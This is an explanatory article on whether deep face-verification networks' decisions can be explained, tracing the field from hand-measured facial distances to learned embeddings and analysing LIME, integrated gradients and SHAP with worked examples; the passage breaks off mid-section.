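# Can the decisions of deep networks be explained? Face verification and the limits of simple explanations

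## How face verification went from measured distances to learned embeddings

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A phone does this when it unlocks for its owner, as does an airport gate when it compares a traveller with a passport photograph. Identification is the larger task of searching a gallery of known people for the one in a new photograph. Current systems do both with deep neural networks, which are programs containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from labelled photographs, without engineers writing rules about features such as noses or chins.

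The networks work very well, but it is hard to say why they accept one pair of photographs and reject another. A traveller stuck at the gate wants a reason, and an engineer wants to find the fault behind a mistake. Both would probably prefer a simple explanation, such as that the network rejected the pair because the eyes are further apart in one photograph. Can such an explanation be true of a deep network, and how would anyone check it?

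The decisions of the oldest face-matching systems can be explained, because these systems added up a handful of measured differences and anyone who has the measurements can redo the sum. The decisions of deep networks can so far be explained only in part. A short formula can approximate how a network behaves on images similar to a given photograph, but the guarantees for such formulas hold only for models that are linear or otherwise simple. An experiment that changes only one feature can support a claim about that feature. Engineers can also build a network whose score is a sum of parts instead of trying to explain a finished one. Proofs from 2022 onward show that an explanation of one decision may rule out very little about how a model behaves unless one already knows what sort of model it is.

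### Measured distances

Work on automatic face recognition began with Woodrow Bledsoe, a mathematician whose small company in Palo Alto depended on defence and intelligence contracts. *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (Bledsoe, 1963) proposed a machine for an easy version of the task, using sharp photographs taken from a single angle. By March 1964 he had moved on to varied angles and lighting, and he concluded that recognition by machine over a large sample of people was "beyond the state of the art".

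Bledsoe got further by having a person locate the facial features. The University of Texas at Austin's *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe* describes the system he built with Helen Chan and Charles Bisson in 1964 and 1965. An operator used a RAND tablet, an early drawing tablet, to mark landmarks on each photograph, including the centres of the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the point of the widow's peak. The computer turned the coordinates into 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth and the gap between the pupils, and compared them with those on file for every known face. Because heads turn and tilt, the program estimated the pose before making the comparison and corrected the distances to what a frontal view would give, using a standard head that Bledsoe had derived from measurements of seven real ones. It returned the closest records, and Bledsoe counted it a success if a short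 list contained the right person. Peter Hart continued the work at the Stanford Research Institute, where the computer consistently beat people at the same task on more than 2,000 photographs.

Taylor (2024), in *FRT in 'Bloom'*, objects that this code of distances drastically reduced the individual and social nuances between faces. The objection is fair, but this reduction also makes the method easy to explain, because it discards nearly everything about a face and leaves very little to account for.

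Takeo Kanade removed the operator. His thesis of 1973 and a slightly earlier one by Michael Kelly count as the first research on fully automatic face recognition, according to the survey *Face Recognition* (2018). Kanade (1973), in *Picture Processing System by Computer Complex and Recognition of Human Faces*, described a program that found the landmarks itself, first in a coarse scan of the whole picture and then in finer scans of the eyes, nose and mouth. From the landmarks it calculated 16 numbers, mostly ratios of lengths or areas, so that the size of the print made no difference. Kanade put the 16 numbers on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. To compare two faces Y and Y′ he added up the differences:

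d(Y, Y′) = |y₁ − y₁′|ᴷ + |y₂ − y₂′|ᴷ + … + |y₁₆ − y₁₆′|ᴷ

He tried four values of the exponent K. With K = 1 the formula is a plain sum of differences.

Kanade tested the program on 20 young people, 17 men and 3 women, none with glasses, a moustache or a beard. He had two photographs of each, taken a month apart in different places. One photograph per person went into a reference set, and the program had to match each of the other 20 to the reference photograph of the same person. With all 16 numbers, it matched 9 or 10 of the 20 correctly, depending on K. Kanade also measured the same quantities by hand, on enlarged prints with a millimetre scale, and using those measurements gave between 12 and 15 correct matches. He then dropped the three least repeatable numbers, and the best result rose to 15 out of 20 with both the computer's measurements and his own. He chose those three using the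 same 40 photographs that he tested on, so 15 probably slightly overstates the method's accuracy.

Kanade's check of repeatability is more informative than the score. For each of the 16 numbers, he took one photograph and ranked the other 39 by how close their values were to its value. With a number that identified people reliably, the other photograph of the same person would come first. That photograph's average rank was 14.3 with the computer's measurements and 12.7 with his own, while guessing would give 20. Each number alone was very weak evidence of who the person was, and whatever success the method had came from combining them.

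Roberto Brunelli and Tomaso Poggio met the same weakness with better equipment some twenty years later. In the first results of a longer project, Brunelli and Poggio, in *Face Recognition through Geometrical Features*, used 188 photographs of 47 people and had a program measure 22 features of each face, among them the thickness of the eyebrows, the width of the nose, the height of the mouth and eleven radii that trace the chin. The variance of a feature within one person turned out to be only two to three times smaller than its variance between people. They therefore gave each feature a weight, set by hand, for how far they trusted the measurement, and compared two faces x and x′ with a weighted sum of terms of the form

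wᵢ · (|xᵢ − xᵢ′| / σᵢ)^α

where wᵢ is the weight, σᵢ is the spread of the feature across people, and the best value for α was 1.2.

*Face recognition* (Brunelli and Poggio, 1993) reported the project's main result, a comparison of measured features with templates. At the time, templates were small grey-level pictures of parts of a face that a program matched against a new photograph by brightness. Measured features gave about 90% correct recognition, while templates gave perfect recognition on the same test. Measured features were faster to match and took up less memory (22 features fit into 22 bytes), which was a real advantage then. But accuracy mattered more, and from then on the field moved away from quantities that a person could measure with a ruler.

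### Why a weighted sum explains its own decisions

A small example makes clear what was lost. Take a verifier with three measurements: the distance between the pupils, the width of the nose and the width of the mouth, each as a fraction of the width of the face. For two photographs it takes the difference in each measurement, in standard deviations, and computes

score = 0.5 × (eye difference) + 0.3 × (nose difference) + 0.2 × (mouth difference)

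It refuses the pair if the score is above 0.9. Here are two pairs that it refuses.

| | Weight | Pair A: difference | Pair A: contribution | Pair B: difference | Pair B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Nose | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Mouth | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Score | | | 1.25 | | 1.00 |

The system refused pair A because of the eyes, and this statement has an exact meaning. If the eyes had matched, the score would have been 0.25 and the system would have accepted the pair, whereas if only the nose and mouth had matched perfectly, the score would still have been 1.00 and the system would still have refused it. Reducing the difference in the eyes to 1.3 would have been enough for the system to accept the pair.

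In pair B, the eyes contribute the most, but their 0.50 could not have produced a refusal alone. Removing any one of the three differences would make the system accept the pair, so "because of the eyes" gives at best one of three necessary reasons. The weights and the differences are still enough to work out what the system would have done with any other measurements.

They can do so because the contributions add. Half a point of eye difference adds 0.25 to the score whatever the nose looks like, so each line of the table stays valid when the other lines change. An exponent such as Brunelli and Poggio's 1.2 makes each term nonlinear but keeps the terms separate, so the score can still be broken down in a table. Without the exponent, the rule is linear in the differences but not in the raw measurements, because a nose that is too wide and one that is too narrow both raise the score.

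A feature is a property of the input that an explanation refers to, such as the width of the nose. In other settings, it may be a single pixel or a region of the face. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes. In this example, it consists of all combinations of the three differences that score exactly 0.9, which form a flat surface on a graph with one axis for each difference.

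The table explains only the last step. The path from pixels to measurements was already complicated in 1973, because Kanade's program found the pupils by trying a rule, checking the result, and going back to try again with other settings. The explanation still worked because the measurements meant something outside the program. Kanade could lay a ruler on the print and check whether the program had measured the mouth correctly. This would show an error in the measurement, and if the measurement was right, the explanation did not depend on how the program had found it.

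### Learned embeddings

Face recognition abandoned measured distances before it abandoned linear calculation. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) dates the shift away from geometry to the 1990s and to Eigenfaces, a method that Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland devised. Eigenfaces describes a face as a mixture of standard basis images, which look like ghostly averaged faces and which a statistical procedure extracts from a collection of photographs. The description is a list of numbers, one for each basis image. Each number is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, so the calculation that produces the list is linear. But "0.7 of basis image 12" does not refer to anything a person would point to on a face. Eigenfaces also worked poorly when lighting or expression changed, and a series of other hand-designed descriptions followed.

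Deep learning took over in 2014 with DeepFace, a network that researchers at Facebook trained on about four million photographs of some 4,000 people. The survey *About Face* (2021) calls it the first model to beat human performance at verification, while Kim and colleagues describe its benchmark performance as near-human. With DeepFace, designers stopped choosing what to measure in a face and let training determine it.

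FaceNet, from Google, gave the approach the shape that it still has. The network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the face's address in an abstract space. (Engineers also say "template", which by now has nothing to do with Brunelli and Poggio's patches of grey.) Training works on triplets of photographs: an anchor, a positive that shows the same person, and a negative that shows someone else. The procedure adjusts the weights until

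distance(anchor, positive) + margin < distance(anchor, negative)

holds for as many triplets as possible. Most random triplets satisfy this early and then teach the network nothing, so trainers have to hunt for difficult ones.

Later training methods avoid this search by giving each person in the training set a direction and pushing that person's photographs towards it. ArcFace, one of the best known, requires each photograph to be closer in angle to its own person's direction than to anyone else's, by a fixed margin. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) report in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* that an ArcFace network reaches 99.70% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photograph pairs. Identification has improved as much since Kanade's 15 out of 20. Kim and colleagues cite a test by the US standards agency NIST in which the best systems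 searched a gallery of 12.4 million people and missed the right person in 0.13% of cases.

Neither training method refers to parts of the face. The only information training supplies is which photographs show the same person, so the network can use any property of the pixels that helps tell people apart, whether or not it has a name. According to Kim and colleagues, the networks blend all visible cues, including scars, expression and age, into one embedding, so the learned features are "highly discriminative but opaque".

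### A modern verifier, step by step

Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, set out the usual pipeline with its formulas. A preliminary program finds the face in each photograph and aligns it by shifting, turning and scaling it so that the eyes and mouth land in standard places. The aligned image is 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 37,632 numbers. The network converts these into an embedding of 512 numbers. It processes the two photographs separately, with the same weights, so neither photograph affects the other's embedding.

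The comparison itself is short. Write a and b for the two embeddings. Their cosine similarity is

s = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Knoche and Rigoll work with the cosine distance, 1 − s, which carries the same information. The system declares a match if the similarity reaches a threshold.

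The similarity can be calculated by hand if the embeddings have only three numbers. Suppose two photographs have the embeddings (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). Both have length 3, since the squares of their entries add up to 9. The products of matching entries are 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Dividing by the product of the lengths, 9, gives a similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 declares a match. A third photograph with the embedding (2, 2, −1) also has length 3. Its products with the first are 4, 2 and −2, so the similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44, and the system rejects the match.

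Researchers set the threshold using labelled pairs of face images, either genuine pairs of one person or imposter pairs of two. They split the pairs into ten parts. For each part, they find the threshold that gives the most correct answers on the other nine, then apply it to that part. The thresholds differ a good deal between networks. One network that Knoche and Rigoll used had a threshold at a distance of about 0.2, a similarity of 0.8, although distances can run from 0 to 2.

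Any threshold permits two kinds of error. A false match occurs when the system accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two photographs of one person. Suppose the pair with similarity 0.89 shows two sisters. A threshold of 0.8 produces a false match, while 0.9 gives the right answer. If the pair instead shows one woman before and after an illness, 0.8 gives the right answer and 0.9 produces a false non-match. Raising the threshold always trades false matches for false non-matches. Choosing the threshold that gives the most correct answers treats both errors as equally bad, but the operator of a border gate may consider one worse than the other.

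Knoche and Rigoll convert distances into probabilities, because a similarity of 0.89 does not mean that the system is 89% sure. They count how many of the labelled pairs at each distance are genuine and fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the proportions. They then use the curve to estimate, from the distance of a new pair, how likely the decision is to be correct. An operator can use this estimate to decide which pairs to check by eye. It does not explain the decision, though, and two pairs may both have a similarity of 0.89 for completely different reasons.

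### A straight rule on top of a curved map

The last step of the modern verifier looks very much like the old weighted sum. Scale both embeddings to length 1, which leaves the cosine similarity as it was, and hold the first photograph fixed. Its scaled embedding is (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). The similarity to any other face with scaled embedding v is then

s = 0.67 v₁ + 0.33 v₂ + 0.67 v₃

This rule is linear in v, and its weights are the entries of the first embedding. The decision boundary is a plane that cuts through the sphere of all embeddings of length 1, and the accepted embeddings lie on one side of it. For the pair that matched, the three coordinates contribute 0.22, 0.22 and 0.44 to the cosine. Lu and colleagues split the cosine in this way, one term per coordinate, and subtract an equal share of the threshold from each term to see which coordinates favour a match and which count against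 it.

The deep verifier's score can also be broken down exactly in a table, this time with 512 rows. These rows can only be labeled "coordinate 1", "coordinate 2" and so on, rather than "eyes", "nose" and "mouth" as in the older table, and the coordinates are not distances that can be measured on a face with a ruler.

Each coordinate's contribution to the similarity is also partly arbitrary. If all the embeddings of a finished network are rotated together, their lengths and angles stay the same. Every similarity is therefore unchanged, and the verifier makes identical decisions on all pairs of photographs. The contributions, however, do change. If the rotation brings the first embedding to (1, 0, 0), the first coordinate accounts for the entire similarity of 0.89 and the other two for nothing. A training loss that depends only on angles gives no reason to prefer one set of contributions to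 the other. If any directions in the embedding correspond to something nameable, they need not lie along the coordinates.

Even a perfect set of names would leave most of the work undone, because a question about the eyes is a question about the photograph, and the embedding is a nonlinear function of the photograph. The network alternates weighted sums with nonlinear steps, the most common of which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, suppose p and q are the brightness of two pixels, between 0 and 1, and a unit computes p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative. Raising p from 0 to 1 has no effect on the output when q is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when q is 1, so how much pixel p matters depends on q.

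In the weighted sum of three measurements, an eye difference of half a point contributed 0.25 to the total for every pair of faces. In a deep network, which stacks many layers of nonlinear units, the effect of one pixel can depend on all the others. The decision boundary is flat in the embedding space, but in the space of the aligned photograph's 37,632 numbers it can fold in complicated ways, and there may be no short formula that describes it.

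Kanade's program, like a modern verifier, began with complicated processing and ended with simple arithmetic. In between, it produced a list of ratios that Kanade could check against a print, so he could explain a decision from the ratios onward and check the earlier steps separately. A modern verifier has an embedding in place of the ratios. The embedding cannot be checked this way, so an explanation that refers to the face has to trace the decision back through the network to the pixels.

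### Three things that "explain" can mean

Most explanations of these networks are post-hoc, meaning that someone computes them after training, for a network that wasn't designed to be explained. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, in *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, contrast this with intrinsic explainability, where the designer builds the network from parts with a definite meaning, often making it less accurate. They also distinguish local explanations, which concern one or a few decisions, from global ones, which concern the whole model. For example, "The system refused pair A because of the eyes" is a local explanation, while the formula with the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is a global one.

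An explanation is faithful if it is true of what the model computes. John and colleagues rightly list helpfulness to people as a separate requirement. Most viewers will find a picture that highlights the eyes and mouth sensible, since they would look there themselves, but the network may have relied on the hairline. Plausibility is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, and an explanation that only looks right can do more harm than no explanation.

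People use "explain" in at least three senses. In one, an explanation lets its user predict what the model would do if the input were slightly different. A simple formula that approximates the network's behaviour around one photograph explains in this sense. LIME, introduced as a way to explain any classifier, is the best-known method for producing such formulas. A formula like this can predict well even if it works nothing like the network. If the mouth gets wider exactly when the cheeks lift in all the altered photographs tested, as in a smile, a formula that uses the mouth and one that uses the cheeks will predict equally well, though the network may use only one of these features, or neither.

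Settling that requires naming a cause. In this stronger sense, "because of the mouth" means that changing the mouth, with the cheeks and everything else held fixed, would have changed the decision. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention. Even when the claim is true, little may follow about neighbouring cases. If we know that a narrower mouth would have turned a refusal into a match, we still don't know what a wider nose would have done. John and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the features that yields a given different answer. This comes close to the stronger sense, but matches it only if the change can be made to a face without disturbing the rest of it.

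The third achievement is to describe the computation, meaning the steps by which the model got from the input to the output. A deep network always has one complete and faithful description, which is the list of all its weights and the order of operations. That list is useless to the traveller at the gate because it contains millions of numbers, or billions in the largest architectures that Kim and colleagues mention. People hope for a shorter description that is still true, but according to one recent conjecture, only simple functions can be usefully explained at all.

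Nobody needed to distinguish these meanings when a verifier used three measured differences, because its one-line formula covers them all. It predicts what the system does with any other measurements, shows which differences a refusal depended on, and is itself the computation. For a deep verifier, each of these needs different evidence. A heat map colours each region of a photograph by its share in the score, but the map alone does not show which kind of evidence it is meant to provide. The red regions might be those where small changes would move the score, those that caused the decision, or those that fed the most active parts of the network. In a nonlinear function, these need not be the same regions.

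## Straight-line approximations of a single decision, 2013 to 2017

To draw a heat map, a researcher needs a rule that turns the network's behaviour into one number for each pixel or region. Four influential rules appeared between 2013 and 2017: input gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP. All of them describe the output for one input as a weighted sum, the form that made measured distances easy to explain. To apply them to face verification, a researcher keeps one photograph of the pair fixed, so that the similarity score f(x) depends only on the other photograph, x.

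### Input gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so they used the slope of the score at the photograph x₀ instead:

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x₀

The list of these slopes is the gradient. The justification comes from calculus. For a smooth function and small changes,

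f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + g₁ · (change in pixel 1) + g₂ · (change in pixel 2) + …

Backpropagation, which also finds the slopes needed in training, computes every gᵢ in a single pass through the network. For a colour photograph, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute slope among the three colour channels at each pixel and drew these values as a heat map. The map ranks pixels by how much a tiny change in each would move the score.

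They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network without object locations. The maps carry information about where an object is, though that alone does not make them faithful.

### LIME, step by step

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) only needs to run the model, without access to its internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, whether of text, tables or images.

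1. Cut the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. A list z of ones and zeros records which patches are visible, so the original photograph is (1, 1, …, 1).
2. Make a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight for its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.
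5. Find the weighted sum g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … that makes the total of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, with no more than K of the patches included.

Finding the exact best set of K patches would take too long, so LIME selects K patches with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for images, and explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took them about ten minutes.

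Anyone can test the sum's predictions. In an example from the blog post *LIME* (2016), a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, gave a message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME assigned 0.14 of this to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the message's header. Deleting the two words lowered the forest's probability to about 0.31, as the sum predicts. The forest had the right answer for a bad reason, which its 92.4% accuracy on test messages did not reveal.

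Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME helps people notice such a fault, using a deliberately bad model. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The resulting classifier labeled a picture "wolf" whenever it had snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

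| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect is large, but some of it may come from looking at the photographs a second time, since no comparison group did so without explanations. Snow is also an easy fault for LIME to reveal, because it fills whole patches and greying them out removes it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because no patch is more responsible than another. A face verifier that reacts to blur or overall lighting would pose the same problem.

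They also acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They advise measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and reporting the fit along with the explanation.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for a feature that produced the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

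Their remedy is to choose a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, move in a straight line from x′ to x, and average the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x)

In the example, with x′ = 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line were enough to come within 5% of the exact average.

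"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black image as the baseline for object recognition, because it contains no objects and its score is close to zero. The choice is less natural for faces, because a black image still has an embedding, and its similarity to the other photograph may be far from zero. A black pixel also receives an attribution of exactly 0 however the network uses it, because the attribution is multiplied by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, xᵢ − xᵢ′, which is a problem for pupils and dark hair.

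Sundararajan and colleagues supported the method with axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. One axiom is that two networks that give the same output for every input should receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients satisfies the axioms, and gives new proofs of uniqueness from four other sets of axioms. Such proofs show that the method follows from the axioms, but not whether its attributions are useful for answering a user's question.

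### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its players. Imagine revealing the features of an input one at a time and noting how much the expected output changes at each step. The change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. With M features, the attribution of feature i is

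φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions in a weighted-sum explanation that meet three conditions. The attributions and a constant must add up to the model's output, missing features must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

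The proof does not specify how to calculate v. One way to calculate it for a known pair of eyes is to average the network's output over all faces that have such eyes. Another is to paste the eyes into a random collection of other faces and average the output over those. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that different choices of v lead to different Shapley values. The popular version of SHAP approximates the pasting method, so the network has to score faces that would not occur in real photographs.

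An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and 50 patches have about a thousand million million sets. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, runs the model on a sample of masks and fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with different weights. A mask that leaves s of M patches visible has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s patches out of M. For ten patches the weight is 0.1 if nine are visible, 0.0014 if five are, and 0.1 again if only one is. A copy with almost everything hidden therefore counts as much as one that is nearly intact. SHAP is local in the sense that it concerns one decision, but it does not describe the surroundings of the input. Bordt and von Luxburg note that, contrary to popular belief, its values are unrelated to the gradient.

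Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with both baselines at 0. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each number, because they average over both orders of changing the numbers from 0 to their actual values, and the second change always raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either result seems "somewhat subjective".

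| Method | What it holds fixed | What it averages over | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | All other pixels, at their values in the photograph | Nothing | None |
| LIME | The contents of the visible patches | Random masks, weighted by closeness to the original | A fill colour for hidden patches |
| Integrated gradients | The straight line from baseline to photograph | Slopes along that line | One reference image |
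| SHAP | The features already revealed | All orders of revealing features, and the values that replace hidden ones | A collection of background images |

### Models for which the methods are provably right

If the model is a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of its weights. Integrated gradients multiply each weight by the feature's value minus its baseline value. SHAP uses the feature's average in place of the baseline, which gives wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ), as Lundberg and Lee showed for independent features.

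The verifier with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the differences in eyes, nose and mouth shows how the baseline affects SHAP values. Suppose each difference averages 1.0 over many pairs. Pair A had differences of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, so its SHAP values are 0.50, −0.15 and −0.10. They add up to 0.25, the gap between the pair's score of 1.25 and the average score of 1.00. The nose added 0.15 towards a refusal in the original table, but its SHAP value counts against a refusal because the two noses differ less than average. Both numbers are correct, but a traveller who saw only one of them could easily misread it.

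LIME's behaviour on linear models took longer to establish. For tables of numbers, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and records only whether a sampled value falls into the same bin as the original. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that the weight LIME finds for a feature of a linear function is on average proportional to the feature's true coefficient. The factor depends on the neighbourhood width and the bin's edges, and for some settings it is zero.

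An important feature can get a weight of zero. Suppose the output is 3x, x takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the original value is 2, alone in its bin. The output is 6 inside the bin and also averages 6 outside it, where its values are 3 and 9. The yes-or-no feature therefore gets zero weight, even though the output depends only on x.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's default software ignores inputs that a linear function does not use. For models that divide the input space into boxes and give one answer per box, the paper finds artefacts that can mislead. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) extends the analysis to photographs. It finds that the explanations make sense for linear models and simple shape detectors, and that for smooth models LIME's weight for a patch resembles the sum of integrated gradients over its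 pixels.

SHAP has a wider guarantee. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that it recovers every function of the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

up to a constant in each part, however curved the parts are. Brunelli and Poggio's sum with its exponent of 1.2 has this form. A deep network generally does not, because its features interact. Recall the unit that computes p + q − 1 from two pixels, or zero if that is negative. When both pixels are 1 the output is 1, and with black as the baseline SHAP gives each pixel a half. The function 0.5p + 0.5q gets exactly the same attributions, yet in that function each pixel has an effect alone, and in the unit neither has.

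Bordt and von Luxburg's remedy is to also list the joint effects of pairs of features, then triples, and so on. If the list includes groups of every size, it represents any function exactly, but it may need an entry for every set of features. They applied the method to a random forest that predicts income and found that the forest depended on interactions of very high order.

### A function that curves

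The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² equals 1 at the point (1, 0). Its gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂), which is (2, 0) at this point. The zero makes x₂ look irrelevant, but moving x₂ from 0 to 1 doubles the output.

The straight-line approximation at (1, 0) is 1 + 2(x₁ − 1). Subtracting it from f leaves (x₁ − 1)² + x₂², so at distance r from the point, the approximation is wrong by exactly r² in every direction.

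LIME fits a line to sampled points, so the result depends on where the samples lie. If they are spread evenly on both sides of x₂ = 0, the increases on the two sides cancel, and x₂ gets a weight of zero however wide the neighbourhood is. But if x₂ cannot be negative, as with the absolute difference between two measurements, the samples lie between 0 and r, and the best-fitting line gives x₂ a weight of r. The weight of x₁ stays at 2 if its samples are spread evenly around 1.

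| Neighbourhood width r | Largest change the gradient predicts | Error of the gradient at distance r | Fitted weight of x₂, sampled from 0 to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The function and the point are the same in every row, but x₂ seems to matter a twentieth as much as x₁ with a width of 0.1 and just as much as x₁ with a width of 2.

The results of methods that use a baseline depend on it in a similar way. With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients give x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0. With (1, 1) they give 0 and −1, so only x₂ matters. SHAP with background values spread evenly between −1 and 1 gives 2/3 and −1/3. All of these results are correct, but each compares the input with a different baseline, so a report that "x₁ was the important feature" is incomplete unless it also states the method and baseline.

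### How close, and in which variables

Local methods can be defended on the grounds that any smooth function is nearly straight over a small enough region. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, argue that a simple model can approximate a complicated one much more easily near one prediction than everywhere. They are right, and calculus gives a bound on the error. If the slope of f in any direction changes by at most C per unit of distance, the straight-line approximation at distance r is wrong by at most Cr²/2, which can be made as small as one likes by choosing a small enough r. In the example above, C is 2, which gives the error of r².

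But the defence does not specify how small r has to be. If a network contains only weighted sums and steps that replace negative numbers with zero, its embedding is exactly linear in some region around almost every photograph. That region may be too small to contain any change a person could see, and a formula that holds only there would not help the traveller at the gate. Researchers began using proofs in 2022 to settle the separate question of whether even a perfect formula for one region reveals much about the rest of the model.

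The altered copies cannot get arbitrarily close to the original image, because the smallest change LIME can make is to grey out a whole patch. Reducing σ only reduces the weight of those copies. Garreau and von Luxburg observe in *Explaining the Explainer* that, in the tabular version, a very small σ leaves only samples in the same bins as the original, so the fitted model is a constant with no information about the features. With a very large σ, LIME in effect fits one straight line to the entire model.

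A narrow neighbourhood also makes the result less stable. A theorem in *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples that guarantees that LIME's weights settle to within a chosen error. For d patches, this number contains the factors 2⁴ᵈ and exp(4/σ²). Reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 raises the second factor from 55 to almost nine million. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, since the number is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee stable weights with only a few thousand.

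The defence also does not specify the variables. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) argue in *What do algorithms explain?* that all current explanation algorithms address the same question of how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes people can interpret. This involves both approximating the model and translating its inputs into such attributes. They add that there may be no simple and accurate function of this kind, or there may be several. A function that is nearly straight in pixel brightness may be sharply curved in the width of the mouth, and "close" means something different in each case.

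Pixels are a particularly poor choice for measuring the distance between faces. Adding 0.05 to each of the 37,632 values in an aligned photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, brightens it slightly. The straight-line distance between the two versions is 0.05 × √37,632, or about 9.7. Replacing a strip of 40 by 10 pixels around the eyes in the original photograph with another person's eyes changes 1,200 values. If these typically differ by 0.2, the distance is 0.2 × √1,200, or about 6.9, so the photograph with a stranger's eyes is closer to the original than the brighter photograph of the same person.

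### Fitting the line at the decision boundary

In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020), Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues changed both the measure of distance and where they fit the line. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. Distances between these lists match visible differences better than distances between pixels do.

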